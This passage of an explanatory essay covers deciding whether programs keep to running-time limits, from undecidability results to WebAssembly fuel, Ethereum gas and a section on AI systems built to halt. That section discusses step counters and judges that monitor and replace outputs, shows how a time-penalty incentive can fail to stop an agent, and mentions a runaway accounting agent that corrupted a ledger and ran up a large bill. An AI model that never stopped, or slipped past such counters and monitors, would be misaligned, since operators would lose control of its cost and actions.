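If H never halts, the program always takes at least *n*³ steps. If H halts after *t* steps, the program takes about *n*² steps on all inputs of length *t* or more, and the finitely many shorter inputs do not affect the growth rate. The running time is therefore O(*n*²) exactly when H halts. Baldan and colleagues later derived similar results from general assumptions about the machine model, but Viola's argument needs only a step counter. According to Sidles, a 1978 monograph by Hartmanis covers much the same material. Gajser says Viola's answer inspired most of his own undecidability results.

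The difference between the two exponents is large in practice. For a file of 40,000 entries, *n*² is 1.6 billion and *n*³ is 64 trillion, so at a billion steps per second the program would take either 1.6 seconds or almost 18 hours. But even a correct answer about the exponent could mislead an operator. If H halts after a billion steps, the program's running time is O(*n*²), yet it takes *n*³ steps on every file with fewer than a billion entries. A growth rate alone does not bound the running time on any particular file, whereas a limit with explicit constants does.

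In *Are runtime bounds decidable for anything nontrivial?*, Xu asked how far Viola's proof extends to other pairs of growth rates. The proof does not show that constant time is undecidable, because its program needs about *n* steps to find out how long its input is. One of Gajser's constructions avoids this problem by having the program carry out one step of H for each input symbol it reads and stop as soon as H halts. If H halts after *s* steps, the program takes at most about *s* steps, however long the input is. If H never halts, the program reads every input to the end. So even for programs known to take at most roughly *n* steps, no checker can determine in every case whether the number of steps is bounded by some constant, although it can check any particular constant.

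### Refuting a budget and confirming one

Whether a program exceeds a computable limit T(*n*) is semi-decidable, because a search through the inputs will eventually find an overrun if there is one. For the limits in Gajser's theorem, compliance is not even semi-decidable. If a second search could confirm compliance for every program that complies, we could run the two searches side by side, and one of them would always finish. This would decide question 3, which the theorem shows is impossible for these limits.

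This restricts what mathematical proof can achieve. A formal theory, such as ZFC set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, consists of axioms and rules of inference that let a computer check whether a text is a valid proof. A computer can therefore list the valid proofs by checking all possible texts one by one. If a theory proved only true statements and could prove compliance for every program that complies, this search would eventually confirm every compliant program and no others, which no procedure can do. So every theory that proves only true statements fails to certify some programs that stay within their limit on every input. A stronger theory can certify some of these programs, but not all of them.

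For example, suppose H searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Before Wiles's proof, no one could have certified the machine M built from H, although M would have passed every test. If H instead searches for a contradiction in ZFC, M keeps to its limit exactly when ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, M complies, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

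### Whether some polynomial limit holds

Question 4 is harder than question 3 in the sense that it ranks higher in the arithmetic hierarchy, which classifies undecidable problems by "degree of uncomputability" (Hadzilacos 2025, *The arithmetic hierarchy*). A problem's rank depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate when we state the problem in terms of finite checks.

To say that a program keeps to a given limit, we need only one such phrase: *for every* input, the program halts within T(*n*) steps. For each input, that is a finite check. To say that it runs in polynomial time, we need two: *there is* a number *k* such that, *for every* input, the program halts within *n*ᵏ + *k* steps. (For every polynomial, some *k* makes *n*ᵏ + *k* at least as large, so one number is enough to describe the limit.)

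With the additional phrase, no observed run can refute the claim. If a program takes 10¹² steps on an input of 100 symbols, it exceeds *n*⁵ + 5 but stays within *n*⁶ + 6. Any run that finishes, however slow, stays within *n*ᵏ + *k* for some large enough *k*. Only a run that never finishes would exceed the bound for every *k*, and no one can observe that a run never finishes.

| Question | Statement | Can a search confirm every "yes"? | Can a search confirm every "no"? |
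|---|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on this input? | There is a number of steps after which it halts | Yes | No |
| Does it keep to T(*n*)? | For every input, it halts within T(*n*) steps | No | Yes |
| Does it run in polynomial time? | There is a *k* such that, for every input, it halts within *n*ᵏ + *k* steps | No | No |

Hájek (1979), in *Arithmetical hierarchy and complexity of computation*, proved that the set of polynomial-time programs is Σ₂-complete. Σ₂ is the class of problems that can be stated as "there is ... such that, for every ...". Complete means that every problem in the class translates into this one, so none of them is harder. Spector (2011), in the mailing-list discussion *Polynomial Turing machines*, quotes Hájek's remark that the same holds for linear-time and quadratic-time programs.

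We can measure the extra difficulty by imagining a device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. With this device we could decide question 3 for any computable limit, by checking whether the search for an overrun halts. We still could not decide whether a program runs in polynomial time. We could use the device to test *k* = 1, *k* = 2 and so on until we found a *k* that works, but if none does, we would go on testing forever.

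To prove completeness, we can start from a problem known to be Σ₂-complete, whether a program H halts on only finitely many inputs. We build a program that, on an input of length *n*, runs H for *n* steps on each of H's first *n* inputs. It then repeats the search with *n* − 1 and compares the results. If the larger search found a halting input that the smaller one did not, the program counts to 2ⁿ before it stops. Otherwise it stops at once. If H halts on only five inputs, the program is slow for at most five values of *n*, and a large enough *k* covers them all. If H halts on infinitely many inputs, the program is slow for infinitely many values of *n*, and no polynomial bound holds. The program always halts, so a guarantee of halting does not make the problem easier.

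A checker that always finishes and accepts only polynomial-time programs must therefore reject some programs that do run in polynomial time, as *Declassification Policy for Program Complexity Analysis* (Hainry, Kapron and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper studies checkers that prevent growing data from controlling loops. Earlier checkers of this type rejected a standard implementation of bubble sort, a textbook sorting method that takes time proportional to *n*², because it counts the list's length in a variable that grows, then uses that count to control a loop. The paper's new checker accepts the program because it lets the length of growing data control a loop if that length is bounded by the length of non-growing data.

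## Fixed limits: decidable in principle, costly in practice

Questions 1 and 2 concern a fixed limit, such as a billion steps. On a Turing machine, a checker can answer either of them correctly for every program. For question 1, it can simulate the program on a copy of the input and stop at the limit, as Blum's second axiom implies. But this check uses at least as much compute as the run itself. To save compute, an operator needs a checker that predicts the outcome faster than the program reaches it.

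### Predicting a run takes about as long as running it

No checker can always determine correctly, within half a billion steps, whether a program finishes within a billion steps on a given input. Suppose one could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program *p* and uses the checker to test whether *p* finishes within a billion steps when given its own text. D loops forever if the checker outputs yes and stops at once if it outputs no.

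Now we give D its own text as input. If the checker answers yes, D never finishes, and if it answers no, D finishes after half a billion steps plus the few it needs to set up the question. Either answer is wrong, so no such checker exists. The same argument works for any limit T. D runs the checker at full speed as part of its own code, so a correct checker needs almost T steps on D.

This bound does not rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. It is also close to the best possible, because an interpreter for an ordinary programming language can run any program and count its steps with a constant-factor slowdown, and a multi-tape Turing machine can do it in time proportional to T log T.

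The bound applies only to checkers that must be right about every program. For the customer script, a checker that recognises the pair of loops can calculate *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for 40,000 entries in a few operations, even though the script takes 800 million steps to run. A checker that only has to be sound can also be fast. It must reject D, because D would loop forever if the checker accepted it. Once rejected, D stops well within the limit, so the rejection is wrong but harmless.

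*A decidable language that is not in P* (Hadzilacos, 2025) uses the same argument to prove that no polynomial-time method can decide whether a program accepts an input of length *n* within 2ⁿ steps. A polynomial can be larger than 2ⁿ when *n* is small. For example, 2ⁿ does not overtake *n*¹⁰⁰ until *n* is almost 1,000. Hadzilacos therefore pads the self-checking program with states that it never enters, until its text is long enough for 2ⁿ to exceed the polynomial.

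Theorists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its input, so it matters how we write the time limit T. In unary, we write T as a row of T marks. Simulating T steps then takes polynomial time, because the input is at least T symbols long. In binary, a billion takes 30 digits, and each further digit doubles the number of steps we may have to simulate. At a billion steps per second, a 30-digit limit allows about one second, and a 60-digit limit allows about 36 years.

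When T is written in binary, question 1 is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in *n*, and every problem in the class translates into question 1. To translate a problem, we take a program that solves it, change the program so that it loops forever instead of answering "no", and ask whether the changed program halts within the original time bound. Hadzilacos's example shows that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution, so question 1 has none either.

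### Checking every input

Question 2 covers infinitely many inputs, but a Turing machine reads at most one new symbol per step. Gajser argues that a checker therefore needs to try only inputs of at most T symbols, where T is the step limit. If the limit is five steps and inputs are made of bits, the checker needs to try 63 inputs, including the empty one.

For a limit of 1,000 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) binary inputs of length 1,000 alone. The checker can reduce the work by splitting into cases only when the machine reads a new symbol. If the machine always stops after reading ten bits, 1,024 cases are enough, whatever the limit. But a machine that reads 100 bits can still produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

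The argument also implies that any program that reads its whole input, such as the customer script, fails question 2, because some inputs are longer than the limit. A more useful question for the script's operator is whether it finishes within a billion steps on every file up to a given size. A checker can settle that by the same method, since there are finitely many such files.

Both versions are coNP-complete when we write the limit, and any maximum input size, in unary. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Here, "no" means that the program exceeds its limit on some input. That input is the evidence, and checking it means running the program for T steps.

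The problem 3-SAT shows why the question is as hard as any in coNP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. We can write a short program that contains a formula as a constant, reads one bit for each variable and evaluates the formula. If the result is true, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops. The program keeps to a suitable limit on every input exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, confirming that such programs comply is coNP-complete. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives a more direct version, where the NP-complete problem is whether some *n*-bit input makes a given program output 1 within *t* steps.

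Many compliant programs have short certificates of compliance that a checker can verify quickly. But unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt, no proof system can provide such certificates for all compliant programs.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case for some constant *c* > 0. The refutation lowers the worst-case time for 3-SAT as a function of *n*, but it does not affect the diagonal bound on question 1, because that bound does not assume that 3-SAT is hard.

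The new algorithm does affect question 2. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that it gives a faster way to search through all the choices that a multi-tape machine could make in T steps. The exponent of the search time falls from about T to about T(log log T)³/√(log T). Even without its constant factor, this formula is smaller than T only when T has more than about 600 million binary digits. According to the post, the algorithm also gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as subset sum, the problem of whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. The best method for *n* numbers still takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. If a program loops forever when its input picks out such a subset, checking it is as hard as before.

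### Memory limits

A checker can also decide whether a program finishes on a given input within a fixed amount of memory. A configuration of a one-tape machine consists of its state, the position of its head and the contents of its cells, so a machine with *q* states and *g* symbols that stays within *s* cells has at most *q* × *s* × *g*ˢ configurations. If the machine runs for more steps than that without halting or leaving the *s* cells, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. With ten states, two symbols and 20 cells, the checker has to run the machine for at most about 210 million steps, but with 100 cells it may have to run it for about 10³³.

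The checker needs little memory for this, because a counter that goes up to *g*ˢ takes only about as much space as the *s* cells, but counting that high can take too long. A memory limit alone therefore gives almost no useful time limit. A program that uses at most 100 cells could run for far longer than the age of the universe before halting.

Most theorists believe that memory questions have no polynomial-time solution, but no one has proved it. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) gives the best unconditional result. It covers question 1 when the limit of *k* cells is written in unary and the machine's description has at most *k* symbols. Deciding whether such a machine halts within *k* cells takes a multi-tape machine nearly quadratic time, meaning that no method runs in *n*¹·⁹ steps on questions of length *n*, or in *n* to any other fixed power below 2.

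The proof starts from a new way to save memory. Williams showed that a computation of *t* steps on a multi-tape machine needs only about √(*t* log *t*) cells if it can take much more time. For a trillion steps, that is about 6 million cells, ignoring constant factors. The previous best method, from the 1970s, needed about *t*/log *t*, or 25 billion. Williams divides the run into blocks and recomputes a block's result whenever a later block needs it, instead of storing every result.

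No method can answer the memory question in *n*¹·⁹ steps. Every problem solvable with memory proportional to *n* translates into this question with a constant-factor increase in length, so such a method would let us solve all of those problems in about *n*¹·⁹ steps. By Williams's simulation, we could then solve them with *n*⁰·⁹⁵ cells of memory, up to a logarithmic factor. But a diagonal argument like the one for time shows that some problems solvable with *n* cells need more than that.

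Checking a memory limit for all inputs requires a different argument from checking a time limit. If the input is on a separate read-only tape, a machine can read a file of any length while using only *s* cells of working memory, so trying all short inputs is not obviously enough. But a machine limited to *s* cells is a finite automaton that can move back and forth over its input, with one state for each configuration of the working memory. A standard construction turns it into an automaton that reads the input once from left to right. The checker can then search the new automaton's finitely many states for one that means the original machine has exceeded its memory or entered a loop.

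### When one step can multiply numbers of any size

The method for question 2 relies on a Turing machine reading only one symbol per step. If the cost model instead counts each multiplication of two integers as one step, however long the integers are, a single step can take in an input of any length. The question then becomes undecidable even for a fixed limit.

For any polynomial with integer coefficients, such as *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ − 42, we can write a program that reads an integer for each variable, evaluates the polynomial, and loops forever if the value is zero and stops otherwise. Evaluating this example takes six multiplications, two additions and a subtraction, and comparing the result with zero takes one more step. If we count only these operations, the program stays within ten steps on every input exactly when the equation *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 42 has no solution in integers.

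For decades, no one knew whether the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 had a solution in integers. In 2019, Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one in which each of the three numbers has 17 digits. Until then, the program would have passed every test anyone had tried.

Finding a general method for such equations is Hilbert's tenth problem, which David Hilbert posed in 1900. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial with integer coefficients, whether some integer inputs make it zero. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had done much of the earlier work. A checker that answered question 2 under this cost model would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so no such checker exists.

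One particular limit is enough to make the question undecidable, so we don't need a different one for each polynomial. Matiyasevich's theorem also gives a single polynomial with one adjustable parameter, and no algorithm can tell which values of that parameter allow a solution. We can write the parameter into the program as a constant without changing the number of steps, so the same limit works for every value.

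The difficulty disappears if longer numbers take more steps to multiply, as they do on a Turing machine, because the program then exceeds every fixed limit on sufficiently long inputs. It also disappears if every integer has 64 bits, since there are only 2¹⁹² possible inputs, although that is far too many to try. Python's integers can grow without limit, so the question is undecidable for a Python checker that counts each operation as one step.

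### Neural networks that run repeatedly

The same pattern appears when the program is a neural network whose output becomes its next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study networks with at most four neurons per layer. The neurons are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. The network turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, and they ask whether some starting point in a given region leads to a given target region within T passes. If reaching the target means the program has finished, this is a question about running time.

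The problem is NP-complete if we write T, the limit on the number of passes, in unary, and NEXP-complete if we write it in binary. NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time to check the evidence, so no polynomial-time method exists for the binary case. Without a limit on the number of passes, the problem is undecidable, even for a single starting point. For one pass, checking that every starting point in a region leads to an acceptable output is coNP-complete.

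These results match those for Turing machines because the networks can simulate Turing machines exactly. Bournez and colleagues store the tape in the digits of two numbers, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. The bits 101, for example, become 0.313 in base 4, or about 0.859. The network moves the head by multiplying one number by 4, which brings its next digit to the front.

Most points in the starting region do not encode a tape, and one of them might reach the target by accident. The network uses its fourth number to rule this out. That number starts at zero and rises permanently if the network reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and the target region contains only points where it is still zero.

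The proof relies on exact fractions of any length. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 26 base-4 digits, and four 64-bit numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values. On a real computer, the network must therefore either reach the target or return to an earlier state. This makes the unlimited question decidable by the same argument as for memory, but deciding it this way is not practical. Bournez and colleagues also expect the problem to be easier for networks that never magnify the difference between two inputs. Their results do not cover attention, a central component of today's language models.

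### Bounded model checking

Engineers often check fixed limits without trying each input separately. In bounded model checking, a tool translates a limited number of steps of a program into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Suppose a script repeatedly halves a 64-bit whole number *x*, rounding down, for as long as *x* is greater than 1. To check that the loop never makes more than 63 passes, the tool works as follows:

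1. It writes out 63 copies of the loop body and gives *x* a new name in each copy, so that the formula can refer to its value after every pass.
2. It expresses each halving as a relation between the bits of the old value and the bits of the new one.
3. It adds the condition that *x* is still greater than 1 after the last copy, and asks the solver for a starting value that satisfies everything.

The solver finds no starting value that needs more than 63 halvings, because 63 halvings remove all but the top bit. This check covers all 2⁶⁴ starting values at once. If the tool uses only 62 copies, the solver returns a number of at least 2⁶³, and an engineer can run the program on that number to see the overrun.

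The condition in step 3 makes the result a guarantee about running time. Engineers who use bounded model checking to look for other errors, such as writing outside an array, may leave this condition out. If the solver then finds no error, the first 63 passes contain none, but the loop may continue past them.

The formula grows with the number of steps. For the customer script, a file of 100 entries requires 4,950 copies of the comparison, which may be manageable. A file of 40,000 entries requires almost 800 million. An engineer can therefore verify the script for small files but still have no guarantee for the files that customers send.

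SAT solvers are often fast on formulas from real programs, but no one can guarantee that they will finish in a reasonable time on every formula. OpenAI's new algorithm for 3-SAT does not help here. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination of values unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

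## Programs that carry their own step counter

A checker that receives an arbitrary program has to work out how long it will run. An operator can avoid this by adding a clock to the program. The clock computes the limit T(*n*) from the input length *n*, counts down from it by one for each step the program takes, and stops the program at zero. The clocked program stays within its limit on every input, whatever the original program does.

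Clocked programs are easy to check because they all have the same form: standard code for the clock, a formula for T(*n*), and the original program inside. The checker confirms that a program has this form and that the formula is within the operator's budget. It can do this by reading the program's text, without analyzing what the original program does.

The program being timed must not be able to change the counter. A multi-tape Turing machine can keep the counter on a tape that the original program never uses. A Python script could overwrite a counter stored in an ordinary variable, so practical systems keep the counter in the interpreter or the compiled code, where the program can't change it.

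### A checkable program for every polynomial-time function

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay used clocked machines in a 1975 paper on the P versus NP question. They paired every Turing machine with every clock that stops it after *n*ᵃ + *b* steps, where *n* is the length of the input and *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. *A lemma on a total function defined over the Baker–Gill–Solovay set* (da Costa and Doria, 2018) explains why these pairs are useful. The clock ensures that every pair runs in polynomial time. And for any program that already runs in polynomial time, we can choose *a* and *b* large enough that the clock never stops it, so at least one pair computes the same function.

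The set of pairs is decidable. Da Costa and Doria's earlier paper *On the consistency of P = NP with fragments of ZFC* (2000) shows how to translate each pair into an ordinary Turing machine so that an algorithm can recognise the translations. This is compatible with the theorem that the set of all polynomial-time programs is undecidable, because the pairs leave out many polynomial-time *programs*, including the customer script without a clock, even though they include a program for every polynomial-time *function*. A checker that accepts only clocked programs rejects that script, but the agent can add a clock and submit it again.

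However, no algorithm can choose a suitable clock for every polynomial-time program. Suppose one could. For any machine H, we build a program that runs H for *n* steps on an input of length *n*. If H halts at step *s*, the program idles for 2ˢ steps and stops. Otherwise, the program stops at once. The delay is at most 2ˢ steps for any input, so the program runs in polynomial time whether or not H halts. If the algorithm returned the clock *n*² + 1,000, then an input of length *s* would require 2ˢ to be at most *s*² + 1,000, which is false for every *s* above 10. We could therefore run H for ten steps to find out whether it ever halts. The same reasoning works for any clock the algorithm returned, so the algorithm would let us solve the halting problem.

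An operator with a budget doesn't need such an algorithm, because the budget already determines the clock. The operator still doesn't know whether the program can finish its work in that time.

### The cost of the clock

Computing the limit takes time too. Theorists call a limit T(*n*) time-constructible if a machine can compute it in time proportional to T(*n*). Ordinary polynomials such as *n*² + 1 have this property. If the limit is instead the *n*th prime number, the limit for a file of 40,000 entries is 479,909 steps. A clock that finds this prime by trial division needs more than three million divisions, so it would exceed the budget before the program started.

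Counting also adds overhead. On a multi-tape machine, the clock can keep the count in binary. Subtracting one changes only the last digit half of the time, two digits a quarter of the time, and so on, which averages less than two digits per step. The clock therefore slows the program by a constant factor. On a one-tape machine, the head has to carry the count along as it moves, which multiplies the running time by a factor proportional to the number of digits in the count. An operator who wants the total to stay below a billion steps has to set the clock to less than a billion.

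### A guaranteed budget without a guaranteed result

Stopping a program can change its output. In da Costa and Doria's version, a machine that runs out of time outputs 0. If the program counts the duplicates in a file, a user can't tell whether 0 means that the file has no duplicates or that time ran out, so a practical clock should report when time runs out.

How useful the program is depends on its clock. A clock of *n*² steps never stops the customer script, but a clock of 100*n* steps stops it on every file with more than 201 entries. A program that solves 3-SAT by trying all 2ⁿ combinations of values for *n* variables runs in polynomial time if we give it a clock of *n*² + 1,000,000 steps. If each combination counts as one step, the program solves every formula with up to 19 variables, but on larger formulas the clock may stop it before it finds an answer.

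Whether the clock will ever stop a given program is undecidable in general. The clock stops the program on an input exactly when the original program would exceed T(*n*) on that input, so this is the same as question 3. The clock therefore guarantees that the program stays within the budget, but not that it finishes its work.

### Programs that query an outside source

A script may call a search service or a database while it runs. Theorists model such a program as an oracle machine, a Turing machine that can write a query on a special tape and receive the answer from an oracle in one step. Kawamura and Steinberg (2017), in *Polynomial running times for polynomial-time oracle machines*, note that this resembles how programmers think about subroutines. The time the subroutine takes doesn't count, and a program that receives a long answer gets more time to process it.

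The limit then depends on the oracle as well as on the input. Let *l*(*n*) be the length of the longest answer to any query of up to *n* symbols. A limit counts as polynomial if we can build it from *n* and whole numbers by adding, multiplying and applying *l*, as in *l*(*n*²) + 3*n*. To compute this limit for an input of ten symbols, a clock would need the length of the longest answer to any query of up to 100 symbols. With a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10³⁰ such queries, and any of them might have the longest answer.

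Kawamura and Steinberg proved that no other method of clocking works in general either. Their example is a program that outputs a row of *l*(*n*) zeros. It has to try all the queries of up to *n* symbols, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps. This is within a polynomial limit only if the oracle gives enormous answers, so they consider oracles that are guaranteed to give them, but only at widely spaced query lengths, such as 16, 256 and 65,536. If every answer so far has been short and a huge one is still to come, the program is within its limit and should continue, but if the oracle has no huge answers, the program may already be over its limit. They show that no program can keep to a polynomial limit with every oracle and still give the right output with all the oracles that have huge answers.

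This problem doesn't arise if the limit doesn't depend on the oracle's answers. A clock set to a million steps, or to *n*² steps, works with any oracle because it only counts the program's own steps.

The limit can also rise as answers arrive. For example, we could allow 100 steps for each character of the longest text the program has received so far. With an input of 50 characters, the program starts with a limit of 5,000 steps. If a service then returns 400 characters, the limit rises to 40,000. A clock can enforce this rule because the rule depends only on text that has already arrived.

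However, the rule doesn't limit the total running time. Suppose a service returns every query written out twice, and the program sends each answer back as its next query. A single symbol grows to more than a billion symbols after 30 queries, and each answer raises the limit enough for the program to send the next query. Kawamura and Steinberg therefore add a second counter, which stops the program after a fixed number of answers that are longer than everything before them. This excludes some programs that run in polynomial time. For example, a program that sends *n* queries and reports the length of the longest answer may get a longer answer each time, and the counter would stop it too early.

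Clocking is easier if the oracle never gives a shorter answer to a longer query. A single query of *n* symbols is then enough to find *l*(*n*). Kawamura and Pauly (2014), in *Function spaces for second-order polynomial time*, built clocked machines for oracles of this kind. Each clock handles limits in which *l* is nested up to a fixed depth (*l*(*l*(*n*)) is one level deeper than *l*(*n*)), and no single clock handles every depth.

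### Fuel in WebAssembly

Software that runs untrusted code often uses step counters of this kind. Wasmtime, for example, runs programs in WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that many programming languages can compile to. It can give a program a fixed amount of "fuel" and stop it when the fuel runs out. According to a discussion on the chat server of the Bytecode Alliance (2022), the organisation behind Wasmtime, nearly every instruction uses one unit of fuel, and the compiler inserts the counting code.

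Wasmtime's test suite includes a small loop that counts down from 10 to 0:

| Part | Instructions | Units each time | Times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the function | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting up | Load 10, store it as the counter | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Loop | Read the counter, load 1, subtract, store the result, jump back if it is not zero | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The total is 53 units. The compiled program checks the remaining fuel at the start of each function and at the top of each loop, and stops if none is left. If it starts with only 30 units, it reaches the loop with 27 and has 2 left after five passes. Since 2 is more than zero, a sixth pass begins. That pass uses 5 units, which brings the balance to −3, and the program stops at the next check.

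The program has used 33 units on a budget of 30. It can overrun the budget by at most the cost of the instructions it runs between two checks. Such overruns are normal behaviour in Wasmtime's tests. In one test, a function that costs 4 units runs twice on 6 units of fuel, and only the third call fails.

Checking at loops and function calls is enough because a program without either runs each instruction at most once. Function calls need checks even in a program without loops. Another test has a chain of 17 functions, and each one except the last calls the next one twice. The last function would run 65,536 times, so the program runs out of its 10,000 units.

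Counting one unit per instruction would be a poor measure of work if a single instruction could do an unlimited amount of it, as with the multiplication of very long integers in the previous section. In one of Wasmtime's tests, a single instruction creates an array of 67 million bytes. The test requires this instruction to use 10,000 units of fuel, so Wasmtime can't count it as one unit. Operators can also set how much fuel each instruction uses. One test assigns 23 units to adding two 32-bit integers and 128 to adding two 64-bit integers.

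The compiler adds the counting code only to the WebAssembly program. If the program calls a function in the software running it, that function has to deduct fuel for its own work. Wasmtime allows this, and in one test such a function reduces the remaining fuel from 9,998 units to 1.

### Interrupting by time

Wasmtime also offers a method called epochs, which slows the program less. A separate thread increases a shared number at regular intervals, for example once a millisecond. The program compares this number with a deadline whenever it enters a function or repeats a loop, and stops when the deadline has passed. With either method, the operator can have Wasmtime end the program, or pause it and decide later whether to resume it.

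With fuel, the same program on the same input always stops at the same place, unless something else about the run is random. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* warns that with epochs, a program may stop early in one run, later in the next, and finish in a third. In *Metering options* (spino17, 2024), a discussion on Wasmtime's chat server, Chris Fallin, the engineer who designed epochs, advises against using them to bill customers. Programs share processors, so a customer could pay for the same amount of time in two runs and get different amounts of work done.

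Wasmtime's documentation says that epochs slow programs by about 10% and that fuel slows them more, but gives no figure for fuel. The developer pepyakin measured a 24–34% slowdown for fuel in some small benchmarks. Fallin proposed epochs in *Add epoch-based interruption* (cfallin, 2022) and reported that they were about twice as fast as fuel on some workloads. When he compiled a JavaScript interpreter, the compiled file grew from 54 megabytes to 68 with fuel and to 62 with epochs.

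Fallin attributes almost all of fuel's slowdown to counting, because the program keeps reading the count from memory and writing it back, while the checks add very little. Pepyakin's measurements only partly support this. Removing the checks reduced the slowdown to 10–25%, so they made a noticeable difference in those benchmarks. In another experiment, pepyakin kept the count in a reserved processor register and left out the built-in checks, with the idea that a periodic signal from outside could check the count instead. The slowdown fell to about 5%, which suggests that memory access causes much of the slowdown that remains without the checks.

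The compiler already reduces this overhead by updating the count less often. In *Feature request* (Dayal, 2025), the Wasmtime developer Alex Crichton explains that it adds up the step counts for several instructions and updates the total only before an instruction with an outside effect, such as reading or writing memory. The total has to be correct at that point because the instruction might fail and end the program.

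### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain, runs small programs called smart contracts on many computers at once. Every operation uses a set amount of "gas", and the person who submits a transaction sets the maximum amount of gas it may use. The computers must all agree on the result, including whether the gas ran out. A time limit would not work, because a fast computer might finish a contract that a slow one had stopped.

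*DTVM* (2025) describes a system that runs smart contracts and charges gas for one basic block at a time. A basic block is a series of instructions that always run together, without any jumps into or out of the middle. The compiler adds up the cost of each block in advance. When the program enters a block, it subtracts the whole amount and jumps to an error routine if there isn't enough gas left, so it never overruns the budget. With the prices from the WebAssembly example and a budget of 30 units, the countdown loop would stop after five passes with 2 units left, because a sixth pass costs 5.

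If a contract runs out of gas, Ethereum reverses all its changes but still charges for the gas. This solves the problem of the half-written customer file. An operator can do the same for a script by having it work on a copy of the file and replacing the original only if the script finishes. This can't undo changes outside the operator's control, such as an email the script has already sent.

### AI systems that must halt

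In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that always halt. They define alignment using a judge, a program that approves or rejects each pair of an input and the AI's output. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They argue that developers should therefore build systems from parts with known guarantees, and that halting should be one of those guarantees.

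A single call to a language model halts because the surrounding software ends it after a fixed number of tokens, even if the model hasn't produced its end-of-text token. The agent's loop around these calls may still never end, so Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. Another option is to build the counter into the model, where it forces the output to a final value after a certain number of passes.

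If the system always halts and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and run the judge on every output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable. They suggest that developers aim for limits like 2⁸⁰ steps and avoid ones like 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but even 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. An alternative in their paper that needs less computation is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace rejected outputs with a safe default. This is a form of monitoring, and it also needs the system to halt, because the judge can only check an output once the system has produced it.

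The argument requires a fixed input length, because knowing that a program always halts doesn't make its other properties decidable. For any machine H, we can write a program that, given an input of length *n*, runs H for *n* steps and outputs something harmful if H has halted by then and something harmless otherwise. This program always halts, but it produces a harmful output on some input exactly when H halts, so no checker can decide in every case whether such a program is safe. The same problem arises with a counter that allows more steps for longer inputs, but a fixed step limit avoids it because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

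Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system an incentive to stop. Its utility would be the reward for what it achieves minus a penalty for running time. They require that the penalty always increases and eventually exceeds every possible reward, but these conditions are not enough to make a system halt. Suppose that no reward is above 100 and that the penalty after *t* minutes is 200 − 200/(*t* + 1), which meets both conditions. After an hour, running forever would add less than 4 to the penalty, so an agent that still estimates a 5% chance of earning 100 would do better to continue. If its estimate never falls below 5%, it may never stop.

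The exponential penalty that Melo and colleagues give as an example avoids this, since each further minute is penalised more than the last. But it works only if the trained system actually tries to maximise this utility. The paper shows that, for arbitrary systems, it is undecidable whether a system pursues the objective its developers specified. A counter outside the model doesn't depend on whether the system pursues that objective.

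Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts isn't necessarily aligned. It can do harm in its first few steps. A counter can still limit the damage from a runaway loop. If a counter had stopped the accounting agent with the corrupted ledger after 1,000 calls, the bill would have been about $3,300 instead of $50,000, although the ledger would still have contained the corrupted value.

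## Restricted languages whose running time can be computed

A clock keeps a program within its budget, but it may stop the program before the work is done. Another approach is to write programs in a language with fewer features, so that a checker can calculate an upper bound on the running time from the program's text. Removing more features makes the bound easier to calculate but further limits what the programs can do.

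The simplest case is straight-line code, which has no loops, backward jumps or function calls. Each instruction runs at most once, so a program of 500 instructions takes at most 500 steps. If-statements don't change this because they only skip instructions. For years, the Linux kernel accepted only loop-free bytecode from users. As with fixed limits, the bound is useful only if multiplying very long numbers doesn't count as one step. Otherwise, a program could start with 2, square it repeatedly for 40 steps, and produce a number with more than a trillion binary digits.

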